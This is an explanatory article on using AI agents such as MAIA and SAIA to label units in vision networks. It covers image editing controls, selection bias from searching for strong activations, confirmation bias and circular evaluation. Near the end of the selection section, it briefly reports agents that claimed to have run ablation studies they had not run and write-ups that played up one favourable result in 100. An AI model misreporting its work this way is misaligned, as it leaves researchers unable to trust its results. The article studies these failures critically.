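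Prabhu and colleagues used a milder control, reconstructing photographs without changing their captions. The accuracy of four classifiers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the reconstructions, but fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points on the edited images. This is good evidence that redrawing alone didn't cause the loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that redrawing doesn't affect single units, since accuracy only roughly reflects their activations.

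*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured a more sensitive quantity, the change in the probabilities that a vision-language model gave to different answers, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different probabilities). Removing an object from a picture changed the probabilities by 0.096 on average. Asking the same editing model to preserve the picture changed them by 0.035, more than a third as much.

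When the vision-language model reasoned before answering, the changes were 0.138 and 0.079. Some of the larger effect may come from the reasoning, since a small change to an image could lead the model to reason differently. In both cases removing the object had a real effect, but the researchers would have overstated it without the control. Even this control might not subtract enough, because an instruction to preserve everything may cause less unintended change to an image than an instruction to add or remove something.

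Alavi found that merely redrawing an image changed a classifier's confidence, and so made the control edits with the same editing model. For edits to one region, Alavi redrew that region from a description of what it already contained as the control.

In another experiment, Alavi tested 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When the control was a simple change to the pixels, 10 of the 30 placebos appeared to have a real effect. When the control was an edit of the same type, none did, and all the findings from the first round of the main experiment still held. The second comparison sets placebos against placebos, so their lack of effect is partly a result of that design, but the fact that the main findings held is not.

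Alavi chose the test images for their extreme scores, and any large edit was likely to change those scores. The same could happen when an agent edits a natural exemplar, which activates the unit unusually strongly. Almost any substantial edit may lower the activation, whether or not it changes the feature the unit responds to.

A control edit can also change the thing being tested. Alavi's car images often had a second object in the background. Redrawing the background as a control changed this object about 68% of the time, almost as often as the real edits did (69–73%). Anyone who checks the bow tie picture should therefore check the wristwatch picture too.

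### Edits that disturb less

Alternatively, an agent could let the editing model redraw only part of the image. For example, it could mask the area around a man's neck, have the model draw a bow tie there, and paste back the original pixels everywhere else. The face and background would then be the same in both pictures. But the model might still add a collar inside the mask, and this method can't make changes to the whole image, such as different weather. It also doesn't ensure that the requested change happens. In Alavi's test, none of the three methods succeeded in more than 9% of attempts to add or remove a watermark.

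Pasting in a real object gives more control. An agent could cut a bow tie out of one photograph and place it on a person in another, without generating any part of the picture. Alavi's results show how much this control can help. Classifiers retrained on generated edits reached 72.0–80.0% accuracy on their hardest combinations of object and setting, while those retrained on exact edits, which changed only the intended feature, reached 93.5–98.0%. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object but often failed to change the background.

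Pasted objects can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or the wrong size. Alavi's classifiers were trained on composites, so their training images had the same flaws, but a network trained on ordinary photographs might respond to the edges themselves. The agent could check for this by pasting an irrelevant object of similar size in the same place. Covering part of a photograph with a patch, as in the occlusion study, also avoids using an image generator, but the patch is itself an unusual object.

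Matched photographs avoid synthetic pixels. Ideally, someone would photograph the same person with and without a bow tie, using the same camera and lighting. Small differences in pose and expression would remain, but they should average out over many pairs. Differences that always accompany the tie would not, so the person should keep the same shirt and jacket on. Such pairs are harder to find in an existing dataset, because people who put on a bow tie usually change the rest of their clothes too.

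Taking or finding photographs for every hypothesis would be slow, so an agent could use free-form edits to explore many hypotheses and save the more careful methods for the few on which its explanation depends. If a generated tie, a pasted tie and a photographed tie all raise the activation by a similar amount, the tie is probably the cause, since the three methods have different flaws. If only the generated tie raises the activation, the unit may be responding to an artifact of the editing model rather than to the tie.

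## How does searching for strong responses distort what an agent shows?

Images that an agent keeps because they strongly activated a unit can mislead, even if they show exactly what the agent asked for. Selecting images this way exaggerates how much a concept matters to the unit and can make an irrelevant concept look like the explanation.

### Activation maximization in words

Activation maximization means repeatedly changing an image to raise a unit's activation. Feature visualization does this by adjusting pixels. An agent runs a coarser version of the same search when it writes prompts, measures the activations and writes more prompts like the best ones. It is looking for the prompt p that maximizes a(G(p)), where G(p) is the image generated from p and a(G(p)) is the unit's activation on that image. It has no gradient to show which words to change, so it searches by trial and error.

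Neuroscientists face the same problem, since they can't compute a gradient through a brain. Some use a closed-loop genetic algorithm, which shows a set of images, keeps the ones that evoke the strongest responses, varies them and repeats. This requires extensive repeated measurements, as *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) points out. An agent probably needs fewer, because it can guess that a unit responding to bow ties might also respond to scarves.

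*DEXTER* (2025) makes the search explicit. It learns the words of a prompt by minimizing a loss. For a unit inside the network, this loss is the negative of the unit's activation.

MAIA has no such loss, but Rott Shaham and colleagues instructed it to update its hypotheses only when activations exceed earlier ones, which has a similar effect. Suppose an image of a bow tie produces an activation of 6.0, and an image of a scarf then produces 5.8. The scarf is good evidence that the label "bow ties" is too narrow, but if the rule is read literally, the agent should not update its hypotheses. It should also ignore a second bow tie image that produces only 2.0.

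Another part of the prompt encourages the opposite by telling MAIA to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. But the update rule also appears in the prompt for the dog-breed experiment, where it is poorly suited. A unit fails that experiment if it responds even weakly to a second breed, so the decisive result may be a low activation.

The log can add to the pressure to find strong responses because it includes a reminder to keep experimenting when a response is below the exemplars' threshold. The agent can stop once it gets a strong response.

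### One underwater image

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that when a generated image activates a unit more than the natural exemplars do, MAIA sometimes stops experimenting and gives the unit an overly specific label based on that one image. In one case, it did this after generating an underwater image.

The unit may have responded to something in the picture, such as the color blue, a shape in the water or the generator's style, but a single image can't show which. MAIA needed more underwater pictures, and pictures of the same things on dry land.

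The prompt may have encouraged the narrow label, because it calls for very specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog". It also calls for complete descriptions, but an agent that has stopped experimenting can't discover what its description omits.

### The best of 20 irrelevant images

Suppose an agent tries prompts that have nothing to do with what a unit responds to. The activations will still vary, perhaps following a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If the natural exemplars reach 5.5, one irrelevant image has a 6.7% chance of exceeding that, and the chance that at least one of n images does is 1 − 0.933ⁿ.

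| Irrelevant images tried | Average highest activation | Chance that at least one exceeds 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 29% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 75% |
| 50 | 6.2 | 97% |

An agent that continues until an image scores above 5.5 will always get one eventually, after 15 images on average. False successes are especially likely for difficult units because they tend to get more attempts. The human experts who used MAIA's tools took a median of 7 interactions per unit, but up to 39 for harder ones. If each interaction tested one irrelevant image, the chance of a false success would be 38% after 7 interactions and 93% after 39.

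The example depends on the exemplars being fairly weak. MAIA's exemplars are the top 15 of 50,000 photographs. If photographs and irrelevant generated images had the same normal distribution of activations, all 15 exemplars would typically be above about 7.4, and the chance that any of 20 irrelevant images would exceed that is less than 1%. So irrelevant images will rarely beat the exemplars by luck unless the generator raises the unit's activations in general, as some generators may.

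MAIA's update rule is easier to meet, because it compares each result with earlier experiments. If the images are all irrelevant, the second has a one-in-two chance of producing the strongest response so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 20 images, an average of 2.6 after the first will set a new record by chance. If the agent has measured only generated images, each record looks like a reason to update its hypotheses.

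Selection also favors pictures with mistakes. Suppose a unit ignores bow ties but responds to collars, and one in ten of the agent's bow tie pictures happens to include a collar. The average activation is 4 for pictures without a collar and 6 for those with one. Among the pictures that exceed 5.5, 53% will include a collar, but all of them will include a bow tie, so the agent will probably conclude that the unit responds to bow ties.

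### Fresh images from the winning prompt

To find out whether a winning prompt was just lucky, the agent should generate new images from it and average all of them. Let r be the share of the variation in activations that comes from differences between prompts, with the rest coming from differences between images made from the same prompt. If a prompt won with an activation of s, its fresh images should average about

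4 + r(s − 4)

For a winner at 5.9, that is 4.0 if r is 0, about 5.0 if r is 0.5, and 5.9 if r is 1. The average of ten fresh images has a standard error of at most about 0.3, which is small enough to tell 4.0 from 5.9. Picking the best of the ten instead would bring back the distortion caused by selecting for strong responses.

Raising the success threshold would work less well. To keep the chance of a false success over 20 images at 5%, the agent would need a threshold of about 6.8, and a prompt whose images really average 6.0 would miss it about four times in five.

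The agent can also reduce the role of luck from the start by making several images per prompt. LINE, for example, scores each concept by its average over five images. If all the variation came from the individual images, the highest of 20 such averages would be about 4.8, and the chance of any exceeding 5.5 would be under 1%.

New images test only the prompt that produced them. More images of bow ties can't show whether scarves or microphones also activate the unit, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a unit's true maximum doesn't determine its other activations. The agent has to test things its label leaves out.

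### Do research agents look for contrary evidence?

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always get a yes and won't learn that the rule is broader. An agent that tests the guess "bow ties" only with more images of bow ties can make the same mistake.

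Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar game to 11 language models in *Failing to Falsify*. Up to 45 times, each model stated a guess at the rule and tested a triple. All 11 ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

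Testing examples that fit a hypothesis can show that it is too broad. For example, if a unit labeled "bow ties" responds only to red ones, a picture of a blue bow tie will reveal the error. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but their hidden rules were generally broad, which makes such tests less useful. Broad rules are probably also the more relevant case for an agent that searches for a single strongest image, since its label is likely to be too narrow.

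Agents can also fail to use contrary evidence once they have it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, including chemical analysis and inferring circuit layouts. Agents ignored some of the evidence they gathered in 68% of the traces. They revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the steps in the traces, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

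*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changed the data behind biology questions. When the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, Claude agents noticed it was missing but often kept the answer, and the benchmark still gave them 77% of its credit. The agents often kept the answer even when the researchers reversed the evidence. Harmless changes, such as renaming genes, altered answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation can't explain the results.

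The order in which an agent sees evidence can also affect its conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that order affected agents' final answers more when they searched for documents themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. An interpretability agent gathers evidence in sequence, so a striking image it sees early might influence its conclusions too much.

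None of these studies tested agents on vision units, but the closest evidence is more encouraging. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain components of language models. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and wrote new prompts to see whether they generalized. For a component that seemed to track who gives something to whom, it tried sentences with other verbs, with two people acting, and with companies instead of people.

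But these experiments didn't clearly improve the explanations. The agent's explanations matched those of human experts about as well as explanations from a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't measure the quality of the research process. Claude had also memorized the published findings for at least one of the tasks, which may have helped both versions.

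### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer typically sees a label and a short row of striking images. Suppose the row contains three pictures of bow ties, all with high activations. If the agent made only those three, they are decent evidence for the label. But if they are the best three of 60, the unit could be one that usually doesn't respond to bow ties. The reviewer would need the failed prompts and middling activations to distinguish the two cases, and the row doesn't include them.

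On MAIA's project page, Rott Shaham and colleagues say the pictures are excerpts, note that MAIA often runs many more experiments, and link to a browser with full experiment logs. This is good practice, but someone who sees the pictures copied into a talk or paper may never open the logs.

Agents can also select strong results themselves when they write up their findings. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its experience with such agents, describes them as biased toward optimism. In one of its examples, a write-up emphasizes the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. The account doesn't measure how often this happens.

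Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured a related problem in two systems that automate machine-learning research. They gave each system five candidate projects, ranked by training and validation performance, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. After the reversal, the rate of picking the worst candidate rose from 0% to 49% for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1% to 10% for Agent Laboratory. Both systems had access to the test scores while choosing what to pursue or report, much as MAIA has access to activations while choosing what to log.

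### Remedies inside the agent

MAIA's main safeguard is a separate instance of GPT-4V that describes images without access to the agent's hypotheses. It can catch an image that shows a necktie instead of a bow tie. It can't correct for selection, because it can accurately describe an image that got a strong response by chance. Rott Shaham and colleagues also observed that MAIA used this tool when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complex, but a hypothesis that seems to be succeeding may need the check more. In their code examples, the agent also receives each description under the prompt that produced the image, which reminds it what the image was supposed to show.

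An agent can be told to look for counterexamples, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two such instructions. The first asked the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite, which for a man in a bow tie might mean a man with a bare neck. The second asked it to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement. For the six models that reason before answering, average success rose from 42% to about 56% across the two instructions. The other five models did a little better with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

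Results from Ríos-García and colleagues are a reason to expect less from changing the scaffold, meaning the software and prompts that turn a model into an agent. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But they compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which was designed to make the agent seek counterexamples, so a scaffold built for that purpose could do more.

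*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) requires an agent to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and changing beliefs. The record makes it easier to see when evidence changed the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't ensure that the tests were hard enough. The paper acknowledges that hypotheses the agent rated likely from the start may have survived because they were good, or because the agent never tested them severely.

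A second model can also act as a critic. Goodfire uses critics during and after experiments, and gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. A critic could prompt an interpretability agent to make the missing scarf picture. The critic would need access to the whole run, since it can't check results that the agent left out.

Using a fixed number of images deals with selection more directly. The agent could make ten images for each hypothesis, including the ones it expects to fail, and report the average and range for every set. This takes more computation than stopping at the first success, but generating and measuring each image takes little.

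Stopping rules help if they don't depend on finding a high activation. In the dog-breed experiment, MAIA needed several pieces of evidence to call a unit spurious and a strong response to one breed across varied settings to call it selective. If unsure, it had to lean toward "spurious". These rules are much better than stopping when an image beats the exemplars, although they suit a yes-or-no question more than an open search for a label. A limit on the number of rounds isn't enough on its own. Li and colleagues' SAIA stops after ten rounds, but if no hypothesis has passed its test by then, it returns the best-scoring one, so the result is still selected for its score.

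Complete logs help other people detect selection, though they don't prevent it. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether research projects had reported only their most favorable results. With the paper alone, the model was right 53.5% of the time, close to guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time and caught 67% of the affected projects, up from 32%. It still wrongly flagged 27% of the unaffected projects.

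The software that runs the experiments, not the agent, should write the log. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which test what happens when part of a network is removed, although their code showed they had not. For a system like MAIA, the Python interpreter could save every prompt, image and activation automatically. A second model that had not followed the search could then read all the log's entries in random order and write its own label.

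## Can newly generated images confirm an agent's explanation?

A simple way to check an agent's final label is to generate new images from it and see whether the unit responds as predicted. The agent's confidence can't replace this check. *AnyBottle*, for example, prompts MAIA to stop writing code when it is confident, but an agent can become confident after one lucky image.

New images are good at exposing that mistake. They are less useful for testing whether a label holds for photographs, particularly if the agent found the label with the same generator that makes the test images.

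### Scoring MAIA's labels

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested labels for 300 units, 100 each from ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. MAIA and the one-shot captioning model MILAN each labelled all 300 units. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the units, using MAIA's instructions and tools.

For each label, a new instance of GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. For the label "intricate masks", the first set included a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral set included a red bus and a field of flowers. Three labels for one unit produced 42 prompts, from which another instance of GPT-4 chose the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that least fitted it. The researchers generated the images and measured the unit's average activation on each set.

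If a label is good, the first average should be much higher than the second. Both averages include all seven images, so the score doesn't depend on picking the most striking one.

The test compares each label only with the other labels proposed for the same unit. If MAIA proposes "bow ties" and an expert proposes "scarves", the test shows which kind of picture activates the unit more. But if the unit responds to any dark shape below a face and nobody thinks of that, the 42 prompts may include nothing that reveals it. Even a prompt for a scarf would probably not count against "bow ties", because prompts for red buses and fields of flowers fit that label less well and would fill the seven neutral places. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method "primarily discriminates between labeling procedures" and is informative only if those procedures lead to relevant prompts.

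The table shows average activations on the images that should activate the unit, followed by those on the neutral images.

| Network and layers | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, all layers tested | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| ResNet-152, last stage | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| CLIP, all layers tested | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
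| CLIP, last stage | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |
| CLIP, first stage | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |

MAIA's labels separated the two sets better than MILAN's in all three networks. The gap between the averages was 2.17 for MAIA and 1.57 for MILAN in ResNet-152, and 1.66 and 1.05 in CLIP. For DINO, the paper gives MAIA's neutral average as 0.54, which appears to be an error because the paper's figures for the separate layers average −0.22. Using −0.22 gives MAIA a gap of 2.15, compared with 1.35 for MILAN.

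Most of MAIA's advantage comes from late layers. In CLIP's first stage, the images that should have activated the units according to MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 2.10, barely above the 2.07 for neutral images. With MILAN's labels and the experts' labels, the neutral images activated the units more. The experts' result comes from only two or three units, because they labelled a quarter of the ten in that stage.

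These results might mean that all the labels were bad, but the test may also be unsuitable for such units. Units in early layers often respond to edges, colors and simple textures, which occur in almost any picture. If a unit responds to diagonal stripes, a red bus seen at an angle might activate it about as much as a picture of stripes. The problem doesn't affect every early layer, since MAIA's labels for the first layer of ResNet-152 gave averages of 7.28 and 3.53.

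MAIA did worse than the experts on ResNet-152 and slightly better on CLIP. This is impressive for an automated system, but experts can be wrong too. Haklay and colleagues checked a component of a language model that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word). It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 text examples. MAIA and the experts it was compared with also had the same image generator, so the generator's flaws could have misled both.

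### When the agent and the test share a generator

MAIA used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images for its experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't name the generator that made the images used to test MAIA's explanations. If it was the same one, both sets of images could share that model's textures, mistakes and usual backgrounds.

For example, a unit might ignore clothing and respond to blurred backgrounds, with an activation of 6 for a blurred background and 2 for a sharp one. If the generator usually draws a man in a bow tie as a portrait with a blurred background, the agent sees high activations and labels the unit "bow ties". The percentages below are invented.

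| | Blurred background, with bow tie | Blurred background, without | Difference in average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 90% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Photographs | 30% | 25% | 0.2 |

In photographs, knowing whether someone wears a bow tie would barely help you predict the activation. New generated images would still appear to confirm the label, with a difference of 3.2, and a thousand more from the same generator would only make that estimate more precise.

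Better neutral images would help in this case. If the neutral prompts described men in T-shirts instead of buses and flowers, the generator would probably blur those backgrounds too, and most of the difference would disappear. But such images can't correct for a flaw that appears only with the concept. If the generator always gives bow ties an unnaturally sharp outline and the unit responds to the outline, a comparison with men in T-shirts won't reveal this.

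Switching image generators helps if the new one has different biases. Two generators trained on similar captioned images may both draw bow ties on men at weddings, so a label that passes with both could still be wrong.

Testing with the same generator the agent used to find a label can still refute some labels, such as one based on a single image that happened to activate the unit. The agent chose the label partly because this generator's pictures of the concept activated the unit, so new pictures from the same generator are an easy test, and a failure is more informative than a success. A label that fails is probably wrong if the pictures show the intended concept, but a correct label will also fail if the generator can't draw that concept.

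The test mostly can't refute a label that is too narrow, such as "bow ties" for a unit that also responds to scarves.

### Did generating images improve MAIA's labels?

Rott Shaham and colleagues also restricted MAIA's tools to see which ones mattered. They gave one version only natural exemplars and another only generated images, and they report that both did worse on average than the full system. A third version used DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion, which raised the scores for two of the three networks.

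The detailed figures are hard to interpret because the paper's table doesn't define its three columns, "ImageNet", "SD-v1.5" and "DALL-E 3". "ImageNet" is almost certainly the version with only natural exemplars. "SD-v1.5" could be either the version with only generated images or the full system, but the full system is more likely because the column's neutral averages for ResNet-152 and CLIP, 1.33 and 1.75, match the full system's averages in the main evaluation. If so, the paper gives no figures for the version with only generated images.

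On that reading, adding image generation to natural exemplars widened the gap between the two sets from 1.99 to 2.23 for ResNet-152, from 1.85 to 2.21 for DINO, and from 0.44 to 1.87 for CLIP. The CLIP result looks like strong evidence that experiments with generated images improve labels.

However, the test also uses generated images, which may favor an agent that used such images to choose its labels. An agent that can generate images from its labels with Stable Diffusion will drop labels whose images give low activations, including correct labels that Stable Diffusion draws badly. An agent with only photographs can't adapt its labels in this way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from labels that suit the generator better.

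The DALL-E 3 result has a similar problem. Rott Shaham and colleagues take it as a sign that the quality of MAIA's tools limits its performance, which is plausible if only the agent's generator changed. If DALL-E 3 also made the test images, even identical labels might have scored higher because the new pictures showed the concepts more clearly. The neutral averages don't show which happened, because their slight change when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion was similar in size to the differences between the first two columns.

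The researchers could separate the two explanations by testing both sets of labels on images from both generators. If the labels found with DALL-E 3 also scored higher on Stable Diffusion images, they would probably be better labels. Scoring all the labels on photographs would be even more useful, since neither version of the agent would have practiced on images like those in the test.

### Units with known answers

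Researchers can avoid scoring labels by activation if they build units whose correct labels they already know. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 of these synthetic units. Each uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a written description, and returns that model's confidence as the activation. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responds to one concept only if another is present, such as suits only in pictures that also contain a tie.

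MAIA investigated the synthetic units with its usual tools. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then compared two proposed labels and chose the one closer to the correct label, which they were shown. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53%. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83%.

The judges' choices are better evidence than the activation scores in one respect, because the judges compared words and no image generator could influence them. But their choices show only which label was closer to the correct one. In the paper's example, the correct label was "tail" and the options were "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, though it wrongly leaves out smooth tails.

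Li and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 130 object detectors for SAIA, the successor to MAIA. Each detector was built to depend on something besides the object. For example, one detects birds but gives a lower score if the bird isn't on a beach. Grounding DINO finds the object, and a second model checks for the other feature, such as the beach. The second model is usually SigLIP, but for dependencies on a person's age or gender it is FairFace, a face classifier. The researchers can make the reduction in score large or small, and the benchmark covers 18 types of dependency, including color, material and setting.

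An agent could guess some of the answers without running an experiment, for example that a tie detector responds more strongly to ties worn by men. Li and colleagues therefore included detectors with the opposite bias, such as one that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. SAIA's explanations predicted these detectors' responses less well, though they improved over several rounds. Guessing probably helped SAIA on the ordinary detectors, and the image generator may have helped too, because it almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie.

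Neither benchmark can show whether an agent would notice that a unit responds to generator artefacts, because every correct answer is an ordinary description of something visible and none describes an artefact, such as the smooth skin in Stable Diffusion portraits. The detectors might respond a little differently to generated images, but the benchmarks don't measure this.

The synthetic units also leave out the units most likely to react to a generator's textures, which are those that respond to low-level features rather than to whole objects such as dogs. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that their synthetic units can't imitate edge detectors, or units that respond to the wheel-and-spoke pattern common to flowers and bicycle tires.

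Researchers could add the missing case by making a synthetic unit that responds to dogs but doubles its activation when a second network classifies the picture as generated. A good agent should find that the unit responds to dogs and report that generated images inflate the unit's activation.

### SAIA's test of its own conclusions

SAIA tests the agent's conclusions on new images during the investigation. When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate instance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. FLUX.1-dev generates the images, and the model under study scores them. If the two average scores are too close, the agent receives the results, along with ten natural exemplars, and starts another round.

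In one example, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The highest-scoring new images showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

The agent compares teddy bears in classrooms with teddy bears elsewhere, so the low-scoring pictures also contain the object. This is a much better test of whether the setting matters than MAIA's evaluation, which might compare teddy bears with buses. But images generated from a classroom prompt may also include children, even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

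Li and colleagues scored the final explanations in a similar way. They generated 10 pictures that should score high and 10 that should score low, then counted how often each prediction was right. SAIA beat a MAIA-style agent, a MILAN-style method and the best of ten agents without self-evaluation. The paper's list of tools describes DALL-E 3 as "used for the evaluation". If that means the final scoring, the scores came from a different generator than the one SAIA used to check itself, which makes them more convincing.

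SAIA's scores also rose from round to round, but an agent that revises its answer until it passes a test tends to do better on similar tests. Comparing its explanations with the correct answers is a more independent check. For detectors with strong dependencies, GPT-4 judged SAIA's explanation closer to the truth than a competitor's in 59–62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

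The self-evaluation was good at finding missing conditions. Li and colleagues built five detectors that each required two attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of the detectors, while the MAIA-style agent found both for none. If the agent's explanation is only "wooden benches", some pictures of wooden benches will score low, making the error obvious.

For another five detectors, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both attributes for only one of these detectors, and the MAIA-style agent again found both for none. If a detector gives higher scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach, pictures of wooden benches will all score high. Plastic benches on a beach would reveal the other attribute, but the test may not include any. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops too early because it has already found one attribute that works. The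 same could easily happen with a unit that responds to both bow ties and scarves.

### Faulty generators and real photographs

Li and colleagues also tried to mislead SAIA by tampering with its image generator. In half of the requests, they replaced the prompt with an empty one, so the picture had nothing to do with the experiment. SAIA noticed in 80% of these cases. It often ignored the bad pictures or edited a natural exemplar instead.

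The next test used a tie detector that scored higher for men, and varied how often the generator drew men when SAIA asked for "a person". SAIA found the bias every time, even when the generator always drew a man for "a person". But it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, because it then had to ask for women specifically.

These are the most direct tests of how SAIA handles a generator's tendencies, and the results are encouraging. But it is easy to see that the pictures all show men, and SAIA might be much less likely to notice a texture that neither a person nor Claude can see. The second test also covered only one detector.

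The paper's most useful check for this problem used real photographs. SAIA had found, for example, that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognize teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues selected photographs with and without each attribute and compared the models' average scores.

| Model and object | Difference on generated images | Difference on photographs |
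|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All five effects had the same direction on photographs as on generated images, but their sizes differed. CLIP's effects were smaller on photographs, and the one for wine glasses nearly vanished. YOLOv8's effects were larger on photographs, and the one for bikers was about five times as big. Generated images seem to have been reliable for testing whether each attribute mattered but not for measuring the size of its effect.

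The photographs are an imperfect standard. Pedestrians on crosswalks, for example, may tend to be closer to the camera. The check also covers only five conclusions, all about whole models, and a unit inside a network might be more sensitive to generated textures. Still, if the generator had caused the effects entirely, it's unlikely that all five would have had the same direction in photographs as in generated images.

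### Scoring labels against natural images

Some tests can be applied to labels from any method, whether or not it uses an agent. One of them, *CoSy*, compares generated images of the label with photographs and computes a score called AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph. A score of 0.5 means the label is no better than chance.

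*CoSy* checked its method on output units, each of which stands for a known class, and the method clearly separated correct labels from unrelated ones. For ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random class names had 0.47. For DenseNet-161, the averages were 0.99 and 0.44.

The random labels also suggest that the generator did not raise the activations of these output units regardless of what its pictures showed. If it had, even random labels would have scored well above 0.5, and they didn't. In a separate comparison of four networks, generated images activated the correct output unit slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

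It is unclear how far this applies to units before the output layer. Training pushes an output unit to give similar results for all pictures of its class and to ignore texture that doesn't help identify the class, but a unit in an earlier layer may respond specifically to texture. A randomly chosen class is also an easy alternative to reject. For a unit that detects huskies, "wolf" would be a harder test than "submarine".

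The test becomes circular if a method searches for labels in nearly the same way as *CoSy* scores them. LINE, built by Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for concepts whose generated images strongly activate a unit, and *CoSy* rewards the same thing. LINE also uses *CoSy*'s default image generator, SDXL. LINE's labels may well be good, but a high *CoSy* score would partly show that LINE's search worked as intended.

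### Finding labels in photographs first

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reduces the circularity by basing its labels on photographs and using generated images only for the test. It takes the 20 photographs that activate a unit most, cuts out the most active region of each, and groups similar regions. For each group, CLIP picks the best-fitting descriptions from a fixed list. Stable Diffusion then generates pictures of each description.

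The score is the percentage of these generated images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. For one unit in ResNet-18, the score was 98% for "curly dense coat" but 26% for "small round beards". Both descriptions fitted photographs that strongly activated the unit, so the photographs alone had not shown this difference.

The threshold puts the activations on a meaningful scale by comparing them with the unit's responses to photographs, but it doesn't measure how often unrelated generated pictures would pass. If 30% of them did, a score of 26% would be below that baseline, and a score of 40% would be only weak evidence for the explanation.

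The paper reports an average score of 86.3% for its labels on ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for the best competing method. This comparison favors the new method because its reported average excludes every label that scored below the initial average. If four labels scored 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%, their average would be 60%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 90% without improving any label.

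Without this step, the method scored 72.9%, so discarding labels accounts for about 13 percentage points of its 28-point lead. With its other two steps also removed, it scored 45.6%, worse than the best competitor. Discarding doubtful labels is sensible if a researcher prefers no label to a wrong one, but the researcher should then report the share of units that still have a label alongside the score.

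The paper also tested a network poorly suited to the generator, a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, which look very different from Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same things. The average score was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes, and competing methods' scores fell by 9 to 14 points. The labels may have been worse because CLIP had to choose them from satellite images, but correct labels may also have failed because the generator drew fields and rivers as seen from the ground.

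### A test on models of monkey neurons

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of monkey brains, separates the two stages more clearly and discusses the remaining circularity in unusual detail. It describes what activates 438 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. It uses "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image.

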